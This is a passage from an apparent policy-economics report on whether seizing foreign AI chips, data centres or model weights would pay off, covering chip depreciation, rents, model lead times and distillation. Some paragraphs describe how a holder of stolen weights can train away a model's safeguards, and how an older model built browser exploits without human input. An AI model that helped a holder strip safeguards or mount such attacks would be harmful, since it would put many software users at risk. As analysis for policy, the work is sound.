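A holder might reach its goal through a temporary spurt of improvement that falls short of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could quickly improve one part of the process until another part holds everything back or there is nothing left to gain. For example, software that uses the chips at 50 percent efficiency can at most become twice as fast.

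More recent work suggests that computing power contributed more to Anthropic's acceleration than METR's figures imply. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, looks at the computing power used for research. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more machines for experiments, and counting the growth in research computing power cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80 percent to under 50 percent.

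Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, a seizure that multiplied G42's chips fivefold, as the terms reported in 2025 would have allowed, would roughly double its rate of progress if its research labour stayed the same. The seizure would help only once, because with a fixed stock of chips G42 would then need 3.5 times the research labour to double its rate again.

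Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs to be of much use. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements helped large models much more than small ones. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further adds nothing. In that case, a holder with no new chips would soon stop gaining capability, however clever its AI researchers were.

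### Growing compute and shrinking response times

Whether one seizure is enough also depends on how quickly others can react. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models this for a different bargain, an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. One country starts six months behind and at first gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes.

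During the pause, both countries keep installing chips. The gap between their models stays the same, but the later a country secretly resumes work, the more chips it has. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors therefore have to work faster, which costs more.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from breaking out without a response from the other. Cheating is unattractive if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent. Neither country will pay more for inspections than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating. At the price Gan assumes, that pays for enough inspection only while catching up takes at least 6.9 months, so the agreement can hold until month 18.9. Halving the price extends the limit to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out any agreement.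 If the second country had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and the agreement could never begin at the original price.

These dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs without evidence and took the twelve-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also treats overtaking a paused leader as decisive in itself. In the model's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts after three years and still reaches the most advanced AI first.

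Gan's equations can also show how much a cut-off from new chips would slow a holder down. Suppose a government seizes as much computing power as the leading developer has, with equally good models, but then gets no more chips while the leader's stock keeps doubling.

| Time the leader needs for a given advance | Time the cut-off holder needs |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.2 months |
| 12 months | 17.3 months |
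| 18 months | 31.7 months |

A cut-off delays the holder by about five weeks if its goal is six months away and by more than a year if it is eighteen months away. The size of its initial stock matters much more over short periods. With a quarter of the leader's computing power, the holder would need about 14 months to make the advance that the leader makes in six. If progress were proportional to computing power, a holder that started with as much as the leader would still need only 8.7 months, but one with a quarter as much would need almost three years.

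### Rivals and retaliation

No host is likely to hold as much computing power as the leading developers. The 500,000 chips a year in the UAE's original agreement equal about 8 percent of Nvidia's expected output for 2026. The world's stock of AI computing power also grows 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so a host with 5 percent of it on the day of the seizure would have 2.8 percent six months later.

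The holder also would not have exclusive use of the model, because the contributor would keep its own copy of the weights and others might obtain them too. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher trained in the near future, and perhaps its weights. A seizure could put the holder ahead only if the site held an unusually large share of the contributor's computing power, so that losing it crippled the contributor.

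Patell and Guest doubt that even the United States could turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance, because it would also have to protect itself from a devastating counterattack, including a nuclear one. But rivals who believed that a country was about to gain such an advantage might attack first and accept the risk of nuclear war. They would have less reason to attack if they thought that the advantage would be temporary or were unsure that it was possible.

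This is Powell's problem again, with the holder now as the rising state. A chip embargo might take a year or more to hurt, but an air strike or a power cut could stop a data centre within a day. The smaller, hardened sites that are replacing the UAE's single campus would make seized chips more difficult for anyone else to destroy.

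## How quickly AI chips lose their value

The calculations have mostly assumed that chips lose 35 percent of their earning power a year. The evidence for any single figure is mixed, partly because people use the word "depreciation" for four things. Chips fail physically. Working chips also lose value because newer ones do the same work for less money. AI developers eventually stop using a chip to train their largest models. And even a chip that still works perfectly makes up a smaller share of the world's computing power each year, as factories produce more.

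A holder that wants income, for example from renting out seized servers, should care mostly about the falling cost of equal performance, because that lowers the rent it can charge. It doesn't matter to this holder when frontier developers move on to newer chips, as long as other customers still want the old ones. A holder that wants to build frontier models needs chips that suit large training runs, and enough of them to keep up with rivals that keep buying. Physical failure hurts both kinds of holder, especially after a cut-off, when spare parts stop arriving.

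### Physical failure

Kshirsagar's estimate that chips last one to three years relies partly on an unnamed Google architect, who thought chips in use 60 to 70 percent of the time survive one to two years, and three at most, because of heat and electrical stress. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) gives a much lower failure rate of roughly 9 percent a year, based on Meta's Llama 3 technical report. At that rate, 83 percent of the chips would still work after two years and 57 percent after six.

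The lower rate fits experience better. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, has said that A100 chips sold six years ago still run at full utilisation. Her remark applies only to the chips that survived, but hardly any would be left if the architect were right.

McNulty is more worried about the cluster as a whole. Something is always breaking in a large cluster, and keeping it productive takes engineers who know its quirks. Her example is a $5 billion debt facility that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed in June 2025. If xAI defaults, the lenders may take over its 200,000-chip Colossus cluster near Memphis and rent it to other AI companies until they have their money back. McNulty doubts they would want to, because the cluster could lose its value if its operations team left. A government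 that seized a foreign cluster would have the same problem, and the departing engineers would have less reason to help.

### The case for short lives

The argument that AI chips have short useful lives rests mostly on competition from newer chips. Nvidia now releases a new design roughly every year, and Kshirsagar notes that Nvidia's GB200 runs trained models four to five times as fast as the H100. A three-year-old chip can therefore be obsolete even if it still works properly.

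Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, made a similar complaint in November 2025. He argued that companies should not spread the cost of chips over five or six years when the product cycle is two to three years. He estimated that the large cloud companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware.

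Nvidia argues that older chips remain useful because a chip that has finished training frontier models can run trained ones, and after that it can do general scientific computing. Kshirsagar disputed this in *AI Chip Lifespans*, published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy in December 2025. Nvidia sells more than $115 billion of data-centre equipment a year, and he thinks the market for older chips is far too small to absorb all of it later. Anyone who buys a used H100 also needs power, cooling and expertise, so the likely buyers are mostly companies with old chips of their own to sell. He compares this to Tesla's price cuts on new cars, after which its used cars lost 25 to 30 percent of their value a year.

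In his earlier article, Kshirsagar contrasts chips with the fibre-optic cables that bankrupt telecom companies left behind in the early 2000s. Rivals could buy the cables cheaply and use them for decades, so the cables resemble the mine in the earlier discussion of seizures. A rival that bought three-year-old chips cheaply would soon be competing against companies with much better ones.

### Old chips in a site short of power

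Kshirsagar also argues that old chips can become too expensive to run. An old chip needs more electricity than a new one to do the same work, so once rents fall far enough, its owner would do better to switch it off. He reports that in mid-December 2025 an H100 rented for about $2.10 an hour and an A100 for $1.35, and thinks these rents covered little more than operating costs.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that rents for an H100 would have to fall by more than 90 percent before its owner saved money by switching it off. Epoch AI puts the cost of operating a one-gigawatt site at $0.9 billion a year, or about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If an H100 and its share of the server, network and cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, twice the chip's own rating, it costs about 14 cents an hour to run.

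A better reason to remove a working H100 is that a newer chip could use the same electricity, which can matter a lot where power is scarce. New servers cost about $7,200 a year for each kilowatt they use, by Epoch AI's figures. By March 2026 an H100 rented for $2.35 an hour, so a kilowatt's worth of H100s would bring in about $14,700 a year. Replacing them therefore pays only if the new servers bring in at least $21,900 from the same power, about 1.5 times as much.

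According to Epoch AI's chip data, Nvidia's B200 does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as its predecessor, the H100, and uses 1.7 times the power, so it does 1.47 times as much arithmetic per watt. If rents were proportional to arithmetic, an owner would roughly break even by replacing its H100s with B200s. In December 2025 the older A100 earned slightly more than the H100 per kilowatt of rated chip power.

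Some kinds of work gain far more from new chips than others. Kshirsagar cites an index from the data company Silicon Data that rates Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, as roughly 25 times as efficient as the older chips. An owner renting out chips for such work should replace its H100s as soon as it can.

But this argument assumes that the owner can get newer chips. A holder facing a cut-off can't, so it has no better use in the data centre for the electricity its old chips consume. It would keep an H100 running as long as the chip earned more than the 14 cents an hour it costs to run, or more than a smelter would pay for the power. An American cloud company may therefore retire its chips for poor performance per watt years before a government that had seized chips of the same model would.

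### How long chips train frontier models

Epoch AI's estimate of the "frontier lifespan" of chip designs is the most relevant measurement for a holder that wants to train frontier models. Epoch AI counted a model as frontier if, when it was published, it was among the ten models trained with the most computing power. A design's lifespan runs from its release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Epoch AI left out any design used to train a frontier model in the previous seven months, because developers might use it for another. It chose that cutoff because 95 percent of the gaps between successive frontier models trained on the same modern chip were seven months or less.

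The median lifespan for modern designs, starting with Nvidia's V100, was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. The seven older designs in the data had a median of 2.6 years. Only five modern designs qualified, so one unusual chip could move the median a lot. Leaving out designs still in use may make lifespans look shorter than they are, since the longest-lasting chips are more likely to be left out. But developers often publish a model weeks or months after training it, which makes lifespans look slightly longer.

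Even so, 3.9 years is longer than both Burry's product cycle and Kshirsagar's maximum. New designs arrive every year or so, but developers evidently don't throw out their old chips each time.

An individual chip gets less than 3.9 years at the frontier, however, because that period starts when Nvidia releases the design. According to Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia sold about 3.6 million H100s and closely related H200s by the end of 2024, about three-quarters of them in that year. A customer that bought an H100 two years after the first ones shipped could expect slightly less than two years of frontier training from it. Licensing delays also reduce this time. G42 had received no chips a year after the Gulf agreements, and a year is about a quarter of a typical design's time at the frontier.

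Developers also seem to avoid mixing chip designs when training a model. Epoch AI found only four frontier models that had used more than one. This would be a problem for anyone who seized a campus like Abu Dhabi's, which was to fill up over five years and would contain several generations of chips. They might be able to use its 2.5 million chips for many separate jobs, but could struggle to train one very large model on all of them.

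### Rents in 2025 and 2026

Rents are the best guide to what chips can earn. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley 2026) cites an index from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, in which the spot rent for an H100 (the price without a long-term commitment) fell about 57 percent between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. That is about 34 percent a year, almost exactly the rate assumed in the earlier calculations.

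The decline then reversed. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of 38 percent in five months. If spot rents rose by the same proportion, the average decline since 2023 was only about 19 percent a year, just over half the rate calculated without those five months.

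SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 companies that rent chips or rent them out, and checks the answers against actual deals. It also arranges some deals and sells detailed rental data, so it is not neutral. But its survey covers the kind of contracts used for most chip rentals, which are more informative than the prices cloud companies post online. Kshirsagar may have been comparing prices that few large customers ever paid when he wrote that H100 rents had fallen 70 percent from a peak of over $8 an hour. SemiAnalysis found some customers renewing H100 contracts in early 2026 at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years before.

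The shortage arose because demand for coding assistants, video generators and AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, grew very quickly while rising hardware prices led some companies to delay or abandon new clusters. Memory became several times more expensive, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had gone up. Kshirsagar had predicted that H100s would become untenable to run in power-limited sites once Nvidia's newer chips were widely available. Three months later, customers could hardly find any H100s to rent, even as those newer chips arrived.

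SemiAnalysis also found that old and new chips had partly swapped the roles Nvidia describes, in which chips train models when new and run them as they age. In 2026, large models that many customers use at once ran best on Nvidia's newest linked systems, while H100s could still offer the best value for some training.

The most striking example of a long life for AI chips comes from CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, said in August 2026 that it had signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after Nvidia launched the design, and that older chips cost as much to rent as they had years before, or more. In November 2025 he had said that CoreWeave found a new customer for a batch of H100s coming off contract, at 95 percent of the original price. CoreWeave owns many old chips and borrows against them, so it has a strong incentive to publicise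 its best deals. The nine years are also counted from the design's launch. Nvidia was still selling A100s in late 2023, according to Epoch AI's data, so some of CoreWeave's may be only five or six years old when the contract ends.

By late November 2026 the shortage had eased. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus that built up over the preceding weeks. The Business Times reported that B300 rents had fallen 7 percent since the end of October, which suggests a modest drop so far. The glut Kshirsagar predicted may have arrived a year late, or this may be a lull before the next shortage.

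The prices of new chips give another estimate that depends less on temporary shortages. In Epoch AI's data, an H100 costs about $25,000 and a B200 costs $37,000. Since a B200 does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic, an H100's worth of computing cost about $14,600 when the B200 went on sale in late 2024. That is 41 percent less than when the first H100s shipped a little over two years earlier, a decline of about 21 percent a year. The B300, which followed in 2025, cost more and was no faster by this measure.

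A depreciation rate of 20 to 35 percent a year seems reasonable for a holder that wants income, and the higher figure is more likely during a surplus.

### What accountants and lenders assume

According to Feeley, chip owners began depreciating their chips over longer periods, now five or six years at the large cloud companies, during the same two years in which H100 rents fell by more than half. The length of the period greatly affects reported profits. In an example from Kshirsagar, Microsoft spends $40 billion on computing hardware in a year. If the hardware lasts three years, it costs about $13 billion a year, but if Microsoft writes it off over six, its accounts show only half that annual expense. Barclays cut its 2025 earnings forecasts for AI companies by up to 10 percent to allow for shorter hardware lives.

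Company accounts are closer to market values than the critics suggest. A company that writes off a server in equal amounts over six years still values it at half its cost after three, equivalent to a loss of about 21 percent a year. With a five-year life, the rate is about 26 percent. These rates match the fall in the price of new computing power and are a little higher than the fall in rents up to March 2026, but they look far too low compared with the fall in rents up to October 2025.

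Lenders have more to lose from a wrong guess about how quickly chips lose value, since they may end up owning them. In November 2026, a claim of unclear origin circulated that lenders had cut their loans against chips from 80 percent of the purchase price to 50 percent. The deals that Cape Fear Advisors (2026) examined that December in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* look less severe. One $2.6 billion CoreWeave loan covers 70 percent of the cost of the chips. SpaceX, which is leasing chips worth up to $51.3 billion, must first put in 15 percent of the cost in cash, so its financiers cover up to 85 percent. Equipment loans that the borrower guarantees run for 4.5 to 4.75 years.

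We can partly infer from these terms how fast the lenders think chips could lose value. Suppose a borrower repays a loan in equal instalments over four and a half years, and the lender wants the chips to be worth at least the remaining debt throughout.

| Share of the chips' cost that the lender advances | Fastest yearly loss of value that keeps the loan covered |
|---|---|
| 85% | 31% |
| 80% | 33% |
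| 70% | 37% |
| 50% | 45% |

A lender that advances 70 percent is covered if chips lose 35 percent of their value a year, but one that advances 80 percent is not. If lenders really had cut their advances from 80 to 50 percent, they would be preparing for chips to lose up to 45 percent of their value a year, which is faster than H100 rents fell between 2023 and 2025.

Lenders don't rely on the chips alone. Cape Fear Advisors found that the interest rate depended mainly on who backed the loan. A CoreWeave loan backed by a contract with Meta cost 7 percent, and SpaceX paid 8.28 percent on its own credit. Fermi, a developer that borrowed against its turbines and other equipment, paid 12.3 to 16.9 percent, even though turbines last much longer than chips. Musk wrote in October that lenders had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial income from outside AI data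 centres. His company SpaceX has such income from rockets and satellite internet.

Feeley expects many of the smaller chip-rental companies to fail, because their chips lose value faster than the companies repay their loans. He thinks creditors will then recover most of their money from the sites and their grid connections and will treat the chips like leftover stock. If he is right, a host that already owns the site has the part of the project that private investors would most want after a default.

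### A shrinking share of world capacity

A chip's share of the world's computing power falls even if the chip never breaks and its rent never drops. In Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia's AI chips by generation, the generation that includes the A100 supplied 86 percent of the chips' combined computing power at the start of 2023 and 21 percent by the end of 2024, although its own computing power had barely changed. The H100's generation rose from 3 percent to 77 percent over the same period.

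A holder that seized a stock of chips and could not add to it would similarly see its share of world capacity shrink. If world capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, the holder's share falls to 30 percent of its starting level after one year and 9 percent after two. Epoch AI estimated that growth rate by fitting a trend to quarterly chip sales from 2022 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1.

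Sales growth has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 2.5-fold figure, mentioned earlier, is Epoch AI's newer estimate. Epoch AI also estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the latest year. The total stock may grow somewhat faster than sales for a while, because sales grew so fast in 2023 that the older stock is small compared with each year's additions. In 2025, new installations grew 2.7-fold but the stock tripled, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

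A holder that wants to match the leading developers may also need to compare its stock with theirs rather than with world capacity. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the industry's. The table shows how much of its relative size a fixed stock keeps at each of these growth rates.

| Compared with | Growth per year | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
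|---|---|---|---|---|
| World capacity, trend for 2022–2025 | 3.3× | 55% | 30% | 9% |
| World capacity, latest year | 2.6× | 62% | 38% | 15% |
| OpenAI's capacity, 2024 and 2025 | 4× | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| World capacity for running AI agents, latest year | 4.6× | 47% | 22% | 5% |

The last row uses a new Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Agents need all three, and the newest systems have improved in all three. A holder that planned to run thousands of AI researchers on seized chips would therefore fall behind faster than gains in arithmetic speed alone would suggest.

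At the latest year's slower growth rate, the host in the earlier example would still have 3.1 percent of world capacity six months after a seizure, instead of 2.8 percent. Unrepaired failures, at 9 percent a year, would further reduce the 15 percent in the second row to about 12 percent.

A hospital system or an army that needs a fixed amount of computing can use the same chips for years, whatever the rest of the world installs. An owner's falling share of the world's computing power matters only if the owner is competing with someone.

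### Why scarcity cuts both ways

A shortage of chips makes seizing them more profitable. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the rent for an H100 rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, which raised the annual revenue from a chip rented out all year from about $14,900 to $20,600. For a holder with 100,000 of them, that is almost $570 million more a year. Customers who can't find chips elsewhere may also care less about how the owner got them.

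The same shortage makes losing future deliveries more damaging. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the companies it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. A holder that lost its supplier then would have struggled to rent replacement chips at any price, even from a company willing to ignore American sanctions.

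If a shortage raises the rents of old and new chips by the same proportion, the holder's gains from seizing and from cooperating rise by the same percentage, so it needs the same share of the earnings as before. But a shortage also slows the decline in old chips' rents, which weakens the contributor's protection. Under the earlier no-seizure rule, a patient holder needs 22 percent of the earnings if chips lose 35 percent a year and 33 percent if they lose 20 percent. If rents stopped falling and only failures reduced the chips' earnings, it would need 53 percent, about the same as for the medium-lived assets in that calculation. The contributor could afford to pay more, since its own chips would also be earning more.

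In a surplus, seized chips earn less and lose value faster, but replacements are easier to find. Companies with unsold Nvidia servers want buyers, and some intermediaries might not look closely at who is buying. American licence requirements would still hinder a large purchase. Even so, a surplus makes it easier for a smuggler to undercut the 29 percent price difference on which the contributor's threat depends.

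A chip shortage helps a holder that wants frontier models less than one that wants income, because world capacity can keep growing during the shortage. Capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, even though customers struggled to find chips for much of that time. Someone who had seized a cluster of H100s in October 2025 could have charged 38 percent more for them by March, but the cluster's share of the world's computing power would have fallen by about a third.

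## How quickly models lose their value, and what a holder of weights keeps

A seized data centre may contain trained models as well as chips. Whoever controls the servers can copy the weights unless the owner has encrypted them or divided them between sites. Rivals usually overtake a new model within weeks, much sooner than a new chip design displaces an old one. But the copied model still works as it did on the day of the seizure.

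### How long a model stays in front

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

A model that has just lost the lead is usually very close to the new leader. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 with 162.5 points, against 161.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or only about two points every seven weeks. The gap is much larger after a year, with about eight points separating GPT-5 from GPT-5.5.

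Companies also keep the lead longer than their individual models do. In Epoch AI's list of record-holders from September 2024 to June 2026, seven of the twelve changes replaced one OpenAI model with another. OpenAI held the lead from April to November 2025 with four successive models. A developer can keep the lead by releasing its next model, but a holder that has copied one model has only the copied model.

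The pace may be increasing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, scored 174, five points above the previous record. The earlier trend would have put the top score at about 168 by then, so the result came roughly five months early. They caution that it is a single data point.

### How soon a free model catches up

For a holder of seized weights, the more important date is when an open-weight model, which anyone can download for free, becomes as good as the seized one. From then on, the holder could get an equally good model without a seizure.

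*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first public closed model to reach each open-weight model's score on a general index, and counts the days since that closed model's release. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag behind the closed model it matched, Claude Fable 5.1, was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open model. Someone who copied Fable 5.1 on its release day would therefore have had a better model than any free one for only about nine weeks.

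Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months on its own index in early 2026. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier measured four to seven months in the same field, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

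The measured gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to unfamiliar work. All of these figures compare released models, so someone who seized an unreleased model would gain more time.

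Suppose being ahead of the free models is worth 1 unit a year to a holder, and a free equivalent of the copied model appears after six months. The copy is worth at most about 0.5 units. A contributor that keeps supplying its newest models provides 1 unit a year indefinitely, which is worth 10 units at a discount rate of 10 percent. The holder would refrain from copying the weights if cooperation gave it at least 5 percent of that value. If the free equivalent took ten months to appear, the holder would need about 8 percent.

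But open weights also weaken the contributor's threat to cut off access. A holder that loses access to new closed models can switch to free ones a few months behind, so a cut-off does it little harm unless those months matter. The earlier rule stops protecting the contributor when the holder can get replacements elsewhere, as it can here. Because replacement chips aren't free, a company that supplies only models has much less power over the holder than one that supplies the hardware.

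This depends on developers continuing to publish their best weights, which they could stop doing at any time. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that Nvidia bought Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models, in September 2026. An American company therefore controls the most convenient source of free models, though many people keep copies elsewhere.

### The falling price of a given ability

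Developers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the Kimi model slightly above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the price of the newer and better Fable 5.2 at $40 per million, considerably less than Fable 5.1. The price of Fable 5.1's level of ability therefore fell by more than three-quarters in under eight weeks.

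That is only one pair of models, and list prices include profit. Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same task, so Ornn, which sells data on computing prices, compared the cost of whole tasks across eleven open-weight and eight closed models. The cheapest suitable open model cost about a fifth as much as a comparable closed one, although closed models were cheaper at some levels of ability.

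Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led Epoch AI's index in March 2025 with 144.6 points. In April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scored 145.0, and it fits in the memory of a single H100. It has 35 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. A holder selling access to a copied model would be competing with much cheaper models within a year, and perhaps within months.

### What an overtaken model can still do

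A holder can lose its commercial lead while its model keeps every capability it had. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, says many people still pay for the most intelligent model even as open ones improve, because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. A copied model soon loses those customers. But if it could process tax returns or write software when the holder copied it, it still can five years later.

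The developer also keeps its model after a host copies it, so it can continue training the next one. But recovering the site would not undo the developer's loss, whereas it would if the host had taken only servers.

Even models that trail the frontier can be valuable. SemiAnalysis thinks that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that bring in Anthropic's revenue. GLM-5.3 can also do serious damage, even though it was six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. In an offline test by Epoch AI, it broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human input, but it failed against Chrome.

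An old hacking model can remain dangerous even as newer models find and repair the flaws it can exploit, because each published repair points it to another possible target until users have updated their software. GLM-5.3 built its attacks from published repairs that had not yet reached users. Defenders are making many repairs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that 21 notable organisations had disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

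### Running and adapting the weights

Running a large model takes a lot of hardware, but only a small fraction of what a frontier site contains. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro at 3 trillion parameters. If each parameter takes one byte, a single copy fills the memory of 38 H100s. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could hold about 2,600 copies, though fewer in practice because the chips also need memory for the computation itself. The holder of the weights would also need the software that runs the model, which would probably be on the same servers.

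The holder can also train the model further. Kimi K3.1 Pro is July's Kimi K3 with additional training, and it improved a lot at long coding tasks in about three months. The Moonshot staff who did this had also built the original, so other people working from the same weights would probably make slower progress.

A holder of weights can remove a model's safeguards through further training, and the developer can't stop it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no lab can enforce its restrictions once someone has downloaded the weights. The same applies to stolen weights. A closed model that refuses to help the developer's customers with a cyberattack might help a holder who has retrained it.

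### Using the model to train its successor

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer copy much of that model's skill without its weights. The developer avoids much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers, but it has to buy those answers through the service of the model's owner, who can close the developer's accounts.

A holder of the weights doesn't have this problem. It can generate as many answers as its chips allow and see the probability the model gives to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the text alone. The holder could use the answers and probabilities to train a smaller model that does a particular job more cheaply.

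Distillation by itself mostly helps a follower catch up. The holder could improve on the original model by having it attempt each problem many times, checking the results automatically and training on the successful attempts. This is easier in mathematics and programming than in fields where only an expert can recognise a good answer.

Chinese developers offer some evidence of how much distillation matters. They were fairly quiet for two months after American companies strengthened their defences against it, and critics took this as proof that Chinese progress had depended on copying. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, cites Kimi K3.1 Pro to argue that they were wrong. Artificial Analysis expected the model to cut the gap on its index between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3, despite the new defences. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, credits its own architecture for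 K3's gains.

One weakness in the argument is that Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro partly on answers collected before the defences went up. Those defences may also have contributed to the delay to Z.AI's next model. Distillation probably speeds up developers that already know how to train large models, but it is unlikely to account for all their progress.

### More work from the same chips

A holder that receives no new chips can still do more with its old ones, because better algorithms reduce the computing power a task requires. In 2026, its H100s could run a free model such as Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B to do the kind of work that had required the world's best model a year earlier. The holder doesn't have to make these improvements itself, as long as others publish them.

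Some new models also suit old chips. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a sparse one uses only a small fraction. Ornn calculated what it would cost to generate a million tokens on rented chips running at full capacity.

| Chip (year of launch) | Dense model (Llama 2 70B) | Sparse model (gpt-oss-120b) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | $0.28 | $0.12 |
| H100 (2022) | $0.26 | $0.27 |
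| B200 (2024) | $0.16 | $0.15 |

The A100 is the most expensive of the three chips for the dense model and the cheapest for the sparse one. The comparison is rough, because the sparse results for the A100 and H100 come from different test set-ups and Ornn had to estimate the A100's dense figure. It also depends on the A100's low rent, which a holder that had seized its chips would not pay. Even so, changing a model's design can apparently restore some of an old chip's usefulness.

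Better algorithms do less to help a holder keep up with the leading developers, who have them too and keep adding chips. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or roughly four months of progress at the usual rate of 14 points a year. To match that rate with a fixed stock of chips, a holder would have to make its algorithms about 8.6 times as efficient every year.

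### Whether the model can replace the staff who leave

In the economic models discussed earlier, know-how protects an investor because the managers who have it leave after a seizure. A copied AI model could weaken that protection by doing some of the work of the engineers who left.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it AI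 did. Claude at least collaborated on over 90 percent of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

If the estimate is right and the holder had an equally good model, about a quarter of the work could continue after everyone except a few supervisors left. Under Tadepalli's formula for software progress, a laboratory that kept all its computing power but only 26 percent of its research labour would move at about 48 percent of its former speed. If it had kept only 1 percent of its research labour, as estimated in February, it would have moved at about 8 percent. On these assumptions, half a year of progress in AI made losing the staff far less damaging.

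The formula treats all research work as interchangeable, so it tends to overstate what the holder could do. If Claude leads the routine experiments and people decide which experiments to run, the remaining quarter may produce very little. The estimate also comes from a company that still has its researchers, who write the instructions and notice when a result looks wrong. An outsider with the same weights would not have Anthropic's training data or its records of failed experiments, unless those were also on the site.

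The 26 percent figure does not measure how much faster the research goes, either. In the same month, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The rise since February may also exaggerate the change in Claude's ability. A task counts only once Claude goes from collaborating on it to leading it, so a modest improvement can add many tasks at once. Claude also rated its own role in the tasks. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures, which would help.

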